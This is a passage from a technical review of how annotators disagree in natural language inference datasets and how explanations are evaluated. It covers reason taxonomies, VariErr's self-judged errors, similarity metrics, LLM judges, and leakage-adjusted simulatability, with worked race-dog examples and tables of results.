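| Pragmatic | What a speaker implies or takes for granted | "'Some dogs ran' suggests that others didn't." |
| Absence of mention | Something the premise leaves out | "We aren't told that the man is her brother." |
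| Logical conflict | Things that exclude each other | "Nobody can sit and stand at the same time." |
| Factual knowledge | Simple facts about the world | "Ice is cold." |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs and typical causes | "People don't usually swim in a coat." |

The share of items with more than one kind of reason was 61.2% overall, 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Neutral items probably vary less because "the premise doesn't mention it" is so often the obvious reason.

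Some of this variation could come from one person giving two reasons, because the researchers split long explanations into parts. But splitting added only 102 parts to the original 3,006 explanations, so it can account for at most 102 of the 613 varied items. On at least 51% of all items, then, different people gave different kinds of reason. Two people who independently sorted 201 explanations of other items did so fairly consistently (kappa = 0.862), but the categories may still miss some real differences in reasoning.

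### Comparing reasons with labels

e-SNLI's workers explained labels they had been given, so their reasons can't show why people choose different labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight kinds to two datasets in which annotators explained their own labels. LiveNLI has 122 items with at least ten annotators each, and VariErr has 500 items with the same four annotators throughout.

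People who agreed on the label often gave different kinds of reason. On items where all four annotators chose the same label, pairs of annotators gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% of the time in LiveNLI. For LiveNLI, this analysis used the four annotators with the most items in common. On LiveNLI items that received all three labels, pairs still gave the same kind of reason 54% of the time.

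After correcting for chance, Hong and colleagues found that sharing a kind of reason predicted sharing a label better than the reverse. They conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. But the categories may produce some of this result. There are eight kinds of reason and only three labels, so people have more ways to differ in their reasons than in their labels. "Absence of mention" also implies "neutral" almost by definition, so two people who give that reason will nearly always choose the same label.

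The exceptions are useful for finding mistakes. In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who began with some hunches about management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text gives no information about whether they were realistic. Another wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic", but chose contradiction. Both noticed the same missing information, which supports neutral, so the second annotator probably chose the wrong label for their reason. A third annotator also chose contradiction, but argued that someone who writes about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic hunches. Even if that argument is too weak to convince everyone, it is a real difference in reasoning, and the labels alone wouldn't distinguish it from the second annotator's probable mistake.

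### The same people with text and photographs

A person's reason can also change while the label stays the same. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) could replace the caption with the photo. Five people judged 225 items in both forms, always with the text first, and each time gave a label, a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

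Showing annotators the photo didn't reduce disagreement overall. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change in entropy was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the earlier finding about longer contexts. A photo may answer one question, such as whether a woman is indoors, and raise another, such as whether she is smiling.

Riedler and colleagues then compared people's reasons on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave 850 pairs of explanations. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 pairs, and neither changed in 234. In another 157, the person kept the label but changed the reason, so when people kept their label on these items, they changed their reason around 40% of the time.

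Those 157 cases show that a stable label is poor evidence of a stable reason. They don't show that anyone was inconsistent, since somebody who first wrote "the caption doesn't mention rain" may later write "I can't see any rain in the photo" because the evidence has changed. All the items were neutral in SNLI, so the share might be different for contradictions such as the race dog.

Annotators were somewhat less confident on items where they disagreed, but still fairly confident, which suggests that splits don't come mainly from guessing. For the text versions, average confidence was 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items with a 3–2 split. An evaluator therefore can't find the mistakes in a split item just by removing low-confidence labels.

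### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons later

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, designed VariErr specifically to separate mistakes from real differences. They chose 500 items from the part of ChaosNLI that covers speech and many kinds of writing, and worked in two rounds:

1. Four annotators independently gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. They could also answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 explanations.
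2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. If two people chose "neutral" and one of them still accepts their explanation, "neutral" is not an error, whatever the other annotators think. For comparison, the researchers also recorded which explanations at least two of the three other annotators accepted.

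| | Before the second round | Accepted by the author | Accepted by at least two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, added up over all items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average number of labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement on labels (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

By the annotators' judgements of their own explanations, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, which is more items than there were erroneous labels. The larger number apparently includes every item on which someone rejected one of their own explanations, even if the label was not counted as an error.

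Many items still had more than one label after the second round, so mistakes don't explain all the disagreement. The rise in alpha doesn't establish that the removed labels were wrong, because removing labels that most people reject will raise agreement either way.

Some errors are unmistakable. In one item, the premise is that an unnamed group made little effort to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. An annotator labelled this entailment because both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". There is no such speaker, and the explanation may have been meant for another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation, rejected it in the second round.

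### Whether people are good judges of their own mistakes

In another item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that one can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and wrote, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The annotator later rejected this explanation, correctly, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. A vote would have kept the mistake, since two other annotators had accepted the explanation.

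Annotators can also reject their own good reasons. In one item, the premise is that students of human misery can savour its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see it. One annotator chose "neutral" because it wasn't clear that they would be delighted, which seems reasonable. In the second round, this annotator rejected their own explanation and accepted someone else's, that "can savor" implies "will be delighted". The "neutral" label was kept only because another annotator had given a similar reason and stood by it.

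The second round may have caused such changes of mind, since annotators read everyone's arguments while judging their own. Hiding the names reduces the pressure to agree with a particular colleague, but an anonymous argument can still persuade them. Asking annotators to label the item again before they see any explanations would help distinguish those who reconsidered on their own from those persuaded by others.

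The most serious weakness is that people can stand by a bad reason. In one premise, Tommy brings a picture down hard "on his head" as "he" steps across the threshold, and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose entailment because they thought the picture hit Tommy, and all three still accepted this reason later. But the more natural reading is that somebody else came through the door and Tommy hit him. The fourth annotator rejected all three explanations, but this didn't change the result. A majority vote would also have kept "entailment", because most of the annotators shared the misreading.

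The criterion can also count unpopular labels as errors more often, even when they are no less reasonable. Annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. If they did so independently and at the same rate for every label, a label chosen by one annotator would count as an error 11% of the time, but a label chosen by two would do so only about 1% of the time, because both would have to reject their explanations.

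This affects how we should judge tools that search for errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods rank the 878 labels by how suspicious they were. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors. The figure was 47 when ranking by the other annotators' judgements, and about 15 for random guessing. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do much better. But a model that recognized the mistake about Tommy would score lower for flagging it, because a label counts as an error only if the annotator who gave it rejected it.

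### Separating difficult items from strict annotators

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to investigate where VariErr's errors come from. The model builds on measurement error theory, which treats an observed answer as a true value plus several kinds of disturbance. An item may be difficult for everyone, an annotator may have lasting habits, and anyone may have a temporary lapse. The model also allows annotators to have different "true" answers because they interpret an item differently, even when they are paying attention.

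If p is the probability of an error, a simplified version of the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + item effect + annotator effect + occasion effect

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of an error. The model estimates the standard deviation of each effect. A large standard deviation for items means some items produce many more errors than others, and a large one for annotators means some people make, or admit, many more errors than others.

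Chew and colleagues fitted the model with two definitions of an error. Under the first, an annotator makes an error by choosing a different label from the one whose explanations received the most approval. Items then varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30. Under the second, an annotator makes an error by later rejecting their own explanation. Annotators then varied a lot (1.19), while items hardly varied (0.05).

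Under the second definition, a typical annotator's odds of an error are 0.08, which means a 7% chance of rejecting any given explanation. For an annotator one standard deviation above that, the odds are e^1.19, or 3.3, times as high, and the chance is 21%. For one standard deviation below, it is about 2%. Moving between easier and harder items changes the chance by less than one percentage point. Whether VariErr counts an explanation as an error therefore depends much more on who wrote it than on the item.

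The annotators who rejected more of their own explanations might have been careless writers or strict judges. A third analysis suggests they were strict judges. It uses all the judgements, including those of other people's explanations, to separate the effect of the writer from that of the judge. Judges varied a lot in how readily they accepted explanations (1.08), but writers hardly varied in how acceptable their explanations were (0.13). VariErr's error rate for an annotator may therefore mostly measure how strict that person is.

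Chew and colleagues put more weight on another result, that certain writers and judges agreed more than their general habits would predict (0.48). They take this as a sign that people share interpretations, and conclude that VariErr fits the idea of several individual truths better than the idea of a single truth. But in four of the 16 combinations of writer and judge, people judged their own explanations. If they were more lenient with these, that could produce part of the effect. The researchers mention shared shortcuts and shared training as other possible causes, and call the result evidence for real variation, not proof.

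There are further reasons for caution:

- The study had only four annotators, so each estimate of how much people vary rests on four individuals.
- Errors by the first definition were about nine times as likely, in terms of odds, on "ambiguous" items. But an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the same judgements appear on both sides of the comparison.
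- The occasion effect doesn't compare two sittings. It compares two rules for scoring the same answers, so it can't tell us whether people were tired or distracted.

### Habits that last

Annotators also differ in how they write and argue. In LiveNLI, Hong and colleagues found that one person appealed to norms and typical causes in 54% of explanations, while another did so in only 16%. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues tested whether such differences are stable enough to identify people. They trained a program on the labels and explanations for half of VariErr's items, then used it to predict which of the four annotators wrote the explanations for the other half.

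Given one explanation and its label, the program identified the annotator about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average of 50 explanations by the same person, its accuracy rose to 96.4%. The researchers had reduced the influence of each item's content, so the program was detecting something about the annotators.

Annotators may be identifiable by something other than their reasoning. A simpler program that used only features of style, such as length and the use of words like "might", identified the annotator correctly 50.2% of the time. Some annotators also choose "neutral" more often than others. The result shows that differences between annotators aren't just random slips, but an annotator can also make the same mistake consistently. For example, one who always chooses "contradiction" when the premise leaves something out will be very easy to identify, even though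 that choice is wrong every time.

### The race dog, checked again

To use VariErr's procedure on the race-dog item, an evaluator would show the two sentences, without the label, to several new annotators. Each would choose a label and give a reason. A month or more later, they would label the item again before reading and judging the pooled reasons.

Three changes would address the weaknesses above. Annotators should say separately whether each reason is true and whether it supports its label. The pool should include a few reasons the evaluator knows are faulty, to show how strict each annotator is. Someone should check any claim about the wording against the sentences, whatever its author thinks of it.

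The table shows how the evaluator might treat five possible reasons.

| Label and reason | What the check would show | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: "The premise puts the dog in a stadium." | The premise has no stadium | Mistake, even if the author stands by it |
| Neutral: "The hypothesis leaves out the number eight." | True, but a hypothesis needn't repeat every detail | Mistake about the task |
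| Contradiction: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." | True, but people may disagree about whether it is enough | Keep if the author stands by it |
| Contradiction: "A dog cannot be in two places at once." | Works only if the track isn't in the yard | Keep with the race-track reason, as part of the same argument |
| Neutral: "A yard may contain a track." | True, and it challenges both of the reasons above | Keep if the author stands by it |

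*LiTEx* would put the two-places reason under logical conflict and the race-track reason under knowledge of the world. Counting the kinds of reasons would therefore show a difference in reasoning, although both reasons belong to the same argument. The real difference is between the annotators who gave these reasons and the one who chose neutral. All three can agree that tracks in yards are rare and still disagree about whether that is enough to justify a label other than neutral.

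More labels would show how many people are on each side, but wouldn't make either side wrong, whereas an instruction to annotators could. If "contradiction" requires that the hypothesis could not possibly be true, the annotator who chose neutral is right, and the dataset's explanation is too weak for its label. If it is enough that an ordinary reader would take the hypothesis to be false, the dataset's label stands. An evaluator who can't find out which rule applied should keep both labels and judge each explanation by how well it supports the label its author chose.

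## Scoring explanations by similarity to human ones and by ratings

After collecting and checking human reasons, an evaluator still has to judge how good a model's new explanation is. The easiest way is to have a computer measure how similar it is to the human ones, but people or another model can also rate it directly.

### How similarity scores work

For highlights, the computer counts the words that both the person and the model marked. Suppose a person marked "track" and "yard" in the race-dog item, and a model marked "dog", "track" and "yard". Two of the model's three words match (a precision of 2/3), and the model found both of the person's words (a recall of 1). The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, here 0.8. But highlights leave out the reasoning, so someone who believes race tracks are usually in yards could also mark "track" and "yard" and score 1.

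The same calculation works on the words of free-text explanations:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the reference)

The reference "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" has nine words. "The dog cannot be in two places at once" also has nine, but the two share only "in", so F1 is 2 × 1 / 18, or 0.11. "A race track is usually in someone's yard" has eight words, all of them in the reference, so F1 is 2 × 8 / 17, or 0.94. Leaving out "not" made the sentence false and turned it into evidence against the label, but lowered F1 by only 0.06 from the maximum of 1.

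BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, also takes account of word order. It uses the shares of the explanation's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄):

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For the false sentence, the shares are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, which combine to 0.69. The sentence is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty multiplies this by 0.88, and BLEU is 0.61. The two-places sentence has no two-word sequence in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

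| Explanation | Word F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog cannot be in two places at once." | 0.11 | 0 |
| "A dog cannot be in two places at once." | 0.22 | 0 |
| "Yards rarely contain race tracks." | 0.14 | 0 |
| "A race track is usually in someone's yard." (false) | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Changing "The" to "A" doubles the F1 of the two-places sentence without changing the reason it gives. The sentence about yards gives the same reason as the reference but scores only 0.14.

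Embedding similarity is meant to solve the paraphrase problem. A language model turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word. BLEURT uses a model trained to predict how people would rate a text against its reference.

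Under these scores, "rarely contain" should count as close to "not usually in". But the scores still measure closeness to one particular reason, so the two-places sentence can't get full marks. The false sentence may also score highly, since every word in it has an exact match in the reference.

### Attempts to repair the scores

The simplest fix is to collect several references and score each explanation against the one it matches best. If the evaluator adds "A dog cannot be in two places at once" as a second reference, the F1 of "The dog cannot be in two places at once" rises from 0.11 to 0.89. The false sentence about race tracks still scores 0.94, because an extra reference cannot lower a best match. An extra reference can also raise the scores of other false sentences, such as "A dog can be in two places at once", which goes from 0.22 to 0.89.

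Another fix is to compare kinds of reason instead of words, using categories such as those in *LiTEx*. This would stop penalizing paraphrases, but the false sentence would match the reference because both rely on knowledge of the world, while the two-places reason would not match because it relies on a logical conflict. If a program sorts the explanations, it also adds errors. In *LiTEx*, a small language model trained on half of the sorted explanations chose the right category for 70.2% of the rest, and GPT-4o, given descriptions and examples, was right 58.3% of the time.

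Evaluators can also measure how similar people's explanations are to each other and treat that as the highest score to expect from a model. This helps them avoid expecting a score near 1, but a model can exceed the human score even with a false explanation. The two human-style reasons for the race dog have an F1 of 0.22 with each other, and the false sentence scores well above that. Similarly, a published NeurIPS review of the e-SNLI paper points out that the BLEU of the model's explanations was already close to that between annotators, although the explanations were often incorrect.

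### What models matched in LiTEx

*LiTEx* uses the best-match method in one experiment. Three models each wrote several explanations for each of 1,002 labeled e-SNLI items. The researchers compared each explanation with the item's three human ones, kept the highest score, and averaged these scores. In some runs, the models saw only the item and its label. In others, they also predicted which words a person would highlight or received descriptions of the eight kinds of reason.

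| Prompt | GPT-4o: BLEU, cosine | DeepSeek-v3: BLEU, cosine | Llama-3.3-70B: BLEU, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and label only | 0.051, 0.556 | 0.042, 0.428 | 0.046, 0.466 |
| With predicted highlights | 0.051, 0.554 | 0.034, 0.464 | 0.031, 0.367 |
| With kinds of reason (better of two versions) | 0.074, 0.608 | 0.063, 0.556 | 0.078, 0.609 |

The researchers conclude that the kinds of reason guide models better than highlights do. They may be right, but the prompts with kinds of reason also contained an example of each kind, based on real e-SNLI explanations. The models could have copied the style of e-SNLI's annotators, which would raise similarity even if the reasons were no better. The comparison would have been fairer if the models that saw only the item and label had also seen these examples.

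BLEU stayed below 0.08 throughout, even when only the best match among three references counted. The human explanations also became less similar to each other when they gave more kinds of reason, so a low score may only reflect the number of ways to explain an item rather than a bad explanation.

The researchers also measured how much of the human variation the models covered. For each item, they used t-SNE to plot the embeddings of all the explanations in two dimensions, then drew a boundary around the models' explanations. At least one human explanation fell inside the boundary for 15% to 22% of items when the models were given only the item and label, and for 56% to 65% when they were also given the kinds of reason. These figures are hard to interpret because t-SNE distorts distances and areas, and a model's explanations can enclose more human ones if they are more widely scattered.

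A more basic problem appears in one of the items that *LiTEx* presents as fully covered, where the model's explanation roughly matches the human one but neither is a good reason for the label. The premise describes a person standing outside and working with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts. One annotator wrote, "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside." This is backwards, since the premise already places the person outside and the question is whether they are near the coconuts. A model wrote that standing outside implies being close to the coconuts, which is false. *LiTEx* describes the model's sentence as capturing the essence of the human one.

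### Reasons that nobody listed

With enough references, an evaluator might hope to treat any reason that isn't among them as wrong. But references are only a sample of what people happen to write. If a share p of annotators would give a certain reason, the chance that none of n annotators gives it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of people would give a particular reason, the chance that no annotator gives it is 86% with three annotators and 8% with 50. If only 1% would give it, the chance is still 37% with 100 annotators.

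Annotators may never give some good reasons, because they write the first adequate one they think of. For the race dog, a model might write, "The number eight suggests an organized race, and people don't usually hold those in their yards." Annotators might never mention the number when the track is the more obvious clue. Whether the reason is sound depends on what numbers on race dogs mean and where people hold races, not on whether an annotator gave it.

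Similarity scores are still useful for finding copied explanations, or for studying whether a model writes the way people do. An evaluator can also use a low score as a reason to read an explanation, as long as the score doesn't count as a failure in itself and somebody also reads a sample of the high-scoring explanations.

### How well the scores track human judgement

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021), 85 people explained three diagrams of causes and effects, such as an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and the top-rated ones became the references. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between ratings and automatic scores, which is 1 if the explanations have the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

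Ratings of how informative the explanations were had a correlation of 0.13 with standard BLEU, 0.29 with ROUGE-L (another word-based score), 0.37 with BERTScore and 0.39 with BLEURT. The researchers had dropped explanations on which raters were closely divided, so the scores might do worse on a full set.

Two explanations of a diagram about harvests, subsidies, costs and purchases show how similarity scores can differ from ratings. One correctly explains that harvests and subsidies determine the cost, and that purchases depend on the cost. Its median rating was 7 for both informativeness and clarity. The other reads, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and its median ratings were 2 and 1.5. ROUGE-L was twice as high for the bad explanation (0.24 to 0.12), and BERTScore was the same for both. Only BLEURT was clearly higher for the good one (0.51 to 0.30).

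*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study of 3,566 model-written explanations for tasks that combine images and text. Across its three datasets, no automatic score correlated above 0.293 with human ratings. In the paper's example, "she has a big smile" and "her team just scored a goal" could both be correct explanations for answering "yes" to "Is the girl happy?"

The highest correlation was 0.438 for simple questions about photos, 0.208 for a version of SNLI with photos as premises, and 0.138 for questions about film scenes that require a lot of common sense. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lowest for the film questions because their explanations are more complex or speculative, so the same answer can be explained in more ways. If they are right, similarity scores are least reliable on tasks where the reasoning is most underdetermined.

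A score that works poorly on single explanations might still rank whole systems correctly, because random errors average out. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, found little sign of this on e-SNLI. They collected 500 ratings for each of seven models and for the human explanations. The models' BLEU scores differed by up to 10 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), but the ratings of the models with the highest and lowest scores didn't differ significantly. A larger study might have found a small difference. The human explanations ranked in the lower half of the eight sets on every rating question, so getting closer to them isn't necessarily an improvement.

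Smaller studies had similar results. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that BLEU and BERTScore tracked ratings of grammar on ECQA, but not ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which covers explanations of why posts are hateful, BLEURT and BERTScore again did better than word overlap. An evaluator who has to use a similarity score should choose BLEURT or BERTScore over BLEU, but neither replaces reading the explanations.

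### Asking raters separate questions

Ratings don't need a reference, so a rater can accept a good reason that nobody else has thought of. But a broad question like "How good is this explanation?" lets each rater decide what matters. One may reward good grammar, and another may object to the label. It is better to ask the same questions as in an audit of human explanations, each separately: whether each statement is true, whether the statements would support the label if true, and whether they add anything to the item. Raters should also say whether the statements are enough to justify the label.

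The table applies these questions to possible explanations of "contradiction" for the race dog.

| Explanation | True? | Supports the label? | Adds information? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| "No yard is big enough for a dog to run in." | No | Yes | Yes | No, because it is false |
| "The dog is wearing the number eight." | Yes | No | No | No |
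| "The dog can't be doing both of these things." | Disputed | Yes | No | No |

A single overall rating might put the last three close together, although they need different corrections.

Raters need to see the label, since an explanation can be sound only for a particular label. Without it, they can judge only whether the explanation is true and well written. But raters who know the label may read more support for it into a vague sentence. One solution is to hide the label at first and ask which label the explanation supports, then reveal it and ask the other questions.

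Kayser and colleagues had raters answer the question themselves before judging the explanation, and discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. This is a good way to catch careless raters if everyone agrees on the answer. On the race-dog item, it would exclude everyone who chose "neutral", the people most likely to notice that the reference is weak. For disputed items, keeping all the ratings and reporting separately on raters who agreed and disagreed with the reference answer is better.

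They also showed raters a human explanation alongside each model's, without saying which was which. This gave every model's ratings the same point of comparison, so a particularly bad model couldn't make another look good. By contrast, Sun had 12 people rank three explanations of each claim on criteria such as helpfulness and consistency. Ranking is easier than giving a score, but even the top-ranked explanation may be poor.

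### Using a language model as a rater

Rating thousands of explanations by hand takes a lot of work, so many researchers now use language models as raters. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 3,500 explanations of commonsense answers, including some from CoS-E and ECQA. Five people rated each explanation on eight criteria, such as whether its facts were true and how much new information it gave. For one criterion, raters chose which answer the explanation justified, or "none".

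Brassard and colleagues treat a mismatch between that choice and the model's own answer as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. A mismatch is more direct evidence that the explanation fails to support the answer, and a match is little evidence of faithfulness.

When the researchers replaced a randomly chosen human rater with one of the stronger models, agreement among the five raters mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. But the models didn't always match the human majority. The best model's rank correlation with the majority was 0.93 for whether the explanation contrasted the possible answers and 0.84 for which answer it supported, but only 0.54 for whether it contained unnecessary information.

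The researchers also tested whether a model could make up for missing human raters by comparing smaller groups' ratings with the majority vote of all five people. Ratings from two people plus a model had a correlation of 0.83 with this vote, compared with 0.89 for three people. Adding a model to a group of three or more people made almost no difference or slightly lowered the correlation.

Brassard and colleagues therefore recommend against replacing human raters completely. But the comparison favours people, because the third person's vote was part of the five-person majority and the model's was not. A fairer test would compare both the model and the person with the majority vote of five other people. GPT-4o was the best model overall. All the models are from 2024, so the exact numbers are out of date.

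### What newer judges can do

The strongest recent result comes from a task where researchers can check the answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) covers explanations of why a system denied a request. Models judged whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed, among other questions. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one (ties count half). Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67.

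The wording and order of the questions also affected the scores. On a set of 700 explanations, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 when asked only whether acting on the explanation would work, 0.89 when asked only about its overall quality, and 0.94 on quality when asked about the outcome first. Answering the specific question first evidently improved the general rating. This supports asking separate questions, and putting each in its own prompt if the evaluator wants independent answers.

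Such a good result may not carry over to natural language inference. A rule determines whether a request will succeed, whereas nothing similar determines whether "not usually" is enough for a contradiction. Where the only standard is human opinion, the 2026 evidence is weaker:

- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had models and 12 people judge 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed well on causes and on what to do next, but less on whether an explanation was brief enough.
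- In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models mostly reached only fair agreement with one legal expert about which passages justified a court's decision. With just 30 documents, even that was uncertain.
- In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two models agreed closely about which explanations were trustworthy (a correlation of 0.86), while a third agreed with neither. None of the three correlated significantly with human ratings.

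The last result is weak evidence that the models were wrong. The highest correlation with people was 0.498 with a p-value of 0.10, which implies only about a dozen data points, too few to detect moderate agreement reliably. But the result shows that two models can agree with each other without having been shown to agree with people.

People and models may also share preferences. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that both gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer and to those that were harder to read. Reading difficulty correlated more strongly with the models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.31). The longer explanations may have been better, so this doesn't prove bias. An evaluator can check for bias by padding an explanation without changing its reasons, then seeing whether the rating rises.

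Some models are trained specifically as judges. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of several with ratings from 468 crowd workers, who had seen the label. The filter that Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained to select GPT-3's explanations had the highest correlation with the workers' ratings, at 0.484. Two general-purpose judges, Themis and Auto-J, had correlations of 0.387 and 0.123. The filter had learned from ratings of similar explanations, which probably matters more here than being able to evaluate many kinds of text.

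*XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that judges also vary with the prompt and the model. Before using a judge, an evaluator should test it on items from the same task, including explanations with known faults. In the race dog example, a judge that accepts "A race track is usually in someone's yard" shouldn't be used yet.

### High ratings and little use

Even careful ratings don't show whether an explanation helps with the task. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write explanations for the ECQA and e-SNLI datasets. One version learned only to write explanations, while the other also learned to predict labels. A separate program then received each item with an explanation and chose an answer. Three of the researchers also rated 200 samples from each dataset using five yes-or-no questions.

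| ECQA results | Explanation-only model | Model that also predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a valid line of reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| Factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Added new information | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| Similarity to human explanations (BERTScore) | 0.311 | 0.250 |
| Accuracy of the program that used the explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The raters clearly preferred the first model's explanations, which were also closer to the human ones, but the program did equally well with either set. It scored 33.8% without explanations, so both sets helped. Most of the new information in the explanations was false, but Kunz and colleagues suspect it still contained useful hints.

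For example, the models had to explain why "painful memories" was a wrong answer to a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts. The explanation-only model generated a sensible explanation, "Painful memories is not a feeling". The other generated "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person", which is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" might point the program towards a better answer.

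The explanations helped only after the program had trained on model-written ones. When it had trained on human explanations, its accuracy fell to 25.3% and 23.1%, below its score without explanations. It had probably learned to rely on explanations, and it needed training on the model-written ones because these were often wrong. On e-SNLI, the raters found more than two-thirds of both models' explanations valid, but the program was slightly less accurate with them (about 86%) than without (90%).

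The models were small and their explanations were mostly poor, so a current model might give different results. A person also wouldn't use nonsense the way the program may have. But the study shows that the explanations people rate highest aren't always the most useful.

The three raters also agreed little on whether ECQA's human explanations gave valid reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for the two models' explanations. Raters can easily agree about obvious nonsense, but as explanations improve, more of them will be in the range where careful raters disagree. Low agreement may therefore be a sign of difficult cases rather than careless work.

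### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Kayser et al. and Yang et al. both collected ratings only for explanations of correct model answers. This keeps a wrong answer from lowering the rating of its explanation, but it can't show whether raters would have been just as satisfied with explanations of wrong answers.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* gives some reason to worry about this. GPT-4o's arguments for and against an answer both swayed people, and they can't both have moved people towards the truth. This finding doesn't show how often someone would go from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it.

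A wrong answer can have a true explanation. Suppose a model answers the question about keeping milk until Friday with "the cupboard", and explains, "Long-life milk keeps for months in a sealed carton without cooling." The explanation is true and supports the answer, but it isn't enough, because the question doesn't say that the milk is long-life or that the carton is sealed. A rater who checks only the facts could easily miss this.

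To measure the risk, an evaluator can have people answer each question first, then show them a model's answer with or without its explanation and ask whether they accept the answer. The evaluator should include many wrong answers and report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. If explanations increase acceptance of both by the same amount, they make people more trusting without helping them tell which answers are right.

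## Testing what an explanation lets someone else do

An evaluator can also measure what people or programs can do with an explanation, regardless of how it looks. With a good explanation, they might predict a model's answers more accurately, answer questions better themselves, or learn a skill. Like ratings, these tests don't need a reference explanation.

### Predicting the model's answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the answer of the person or model it explains. The observer can be a person or another program. They first guess the model's answer from the input alone, then guess again with the explanation:

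gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The observer has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model labels the race-dog item "neutral" and explains, "A yard may contain a track." If an observer first guessed "contradiction" and guesses "neutral" after reading this, the explanation has helped, whatever the right label is. This makes the test usable on items where people disagree about the right label.

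But an explanation can easily inflate the gain by giving away the answer. If a model wrote "The answer is neutral" or "The answer is contradiction" each time, observers would predict every answer and learn nothing about the reasons. Hase, Zhang and colleagues call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). Ordinary explanations leak too. Someone who reads "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" without seeing either sentence could guess "contradiction" from the word "not".

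Hase and colleagues had T5, a 2019 language model, guess answers from the explanations alone. It was right for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since there were only three options. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, but they wanted to know what else an explanation contributes. They divided the items by whether T5 had guessed the answer from the explanation alone, and gave both groups equal weight:

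adjusted gain = (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items) / 2

The table shows an invented example.

| Items | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 40 (50%) | 68 (85%) | 35 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 (50%) | 11 (55%) | 5 points |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 79 (79%) | 29 points |

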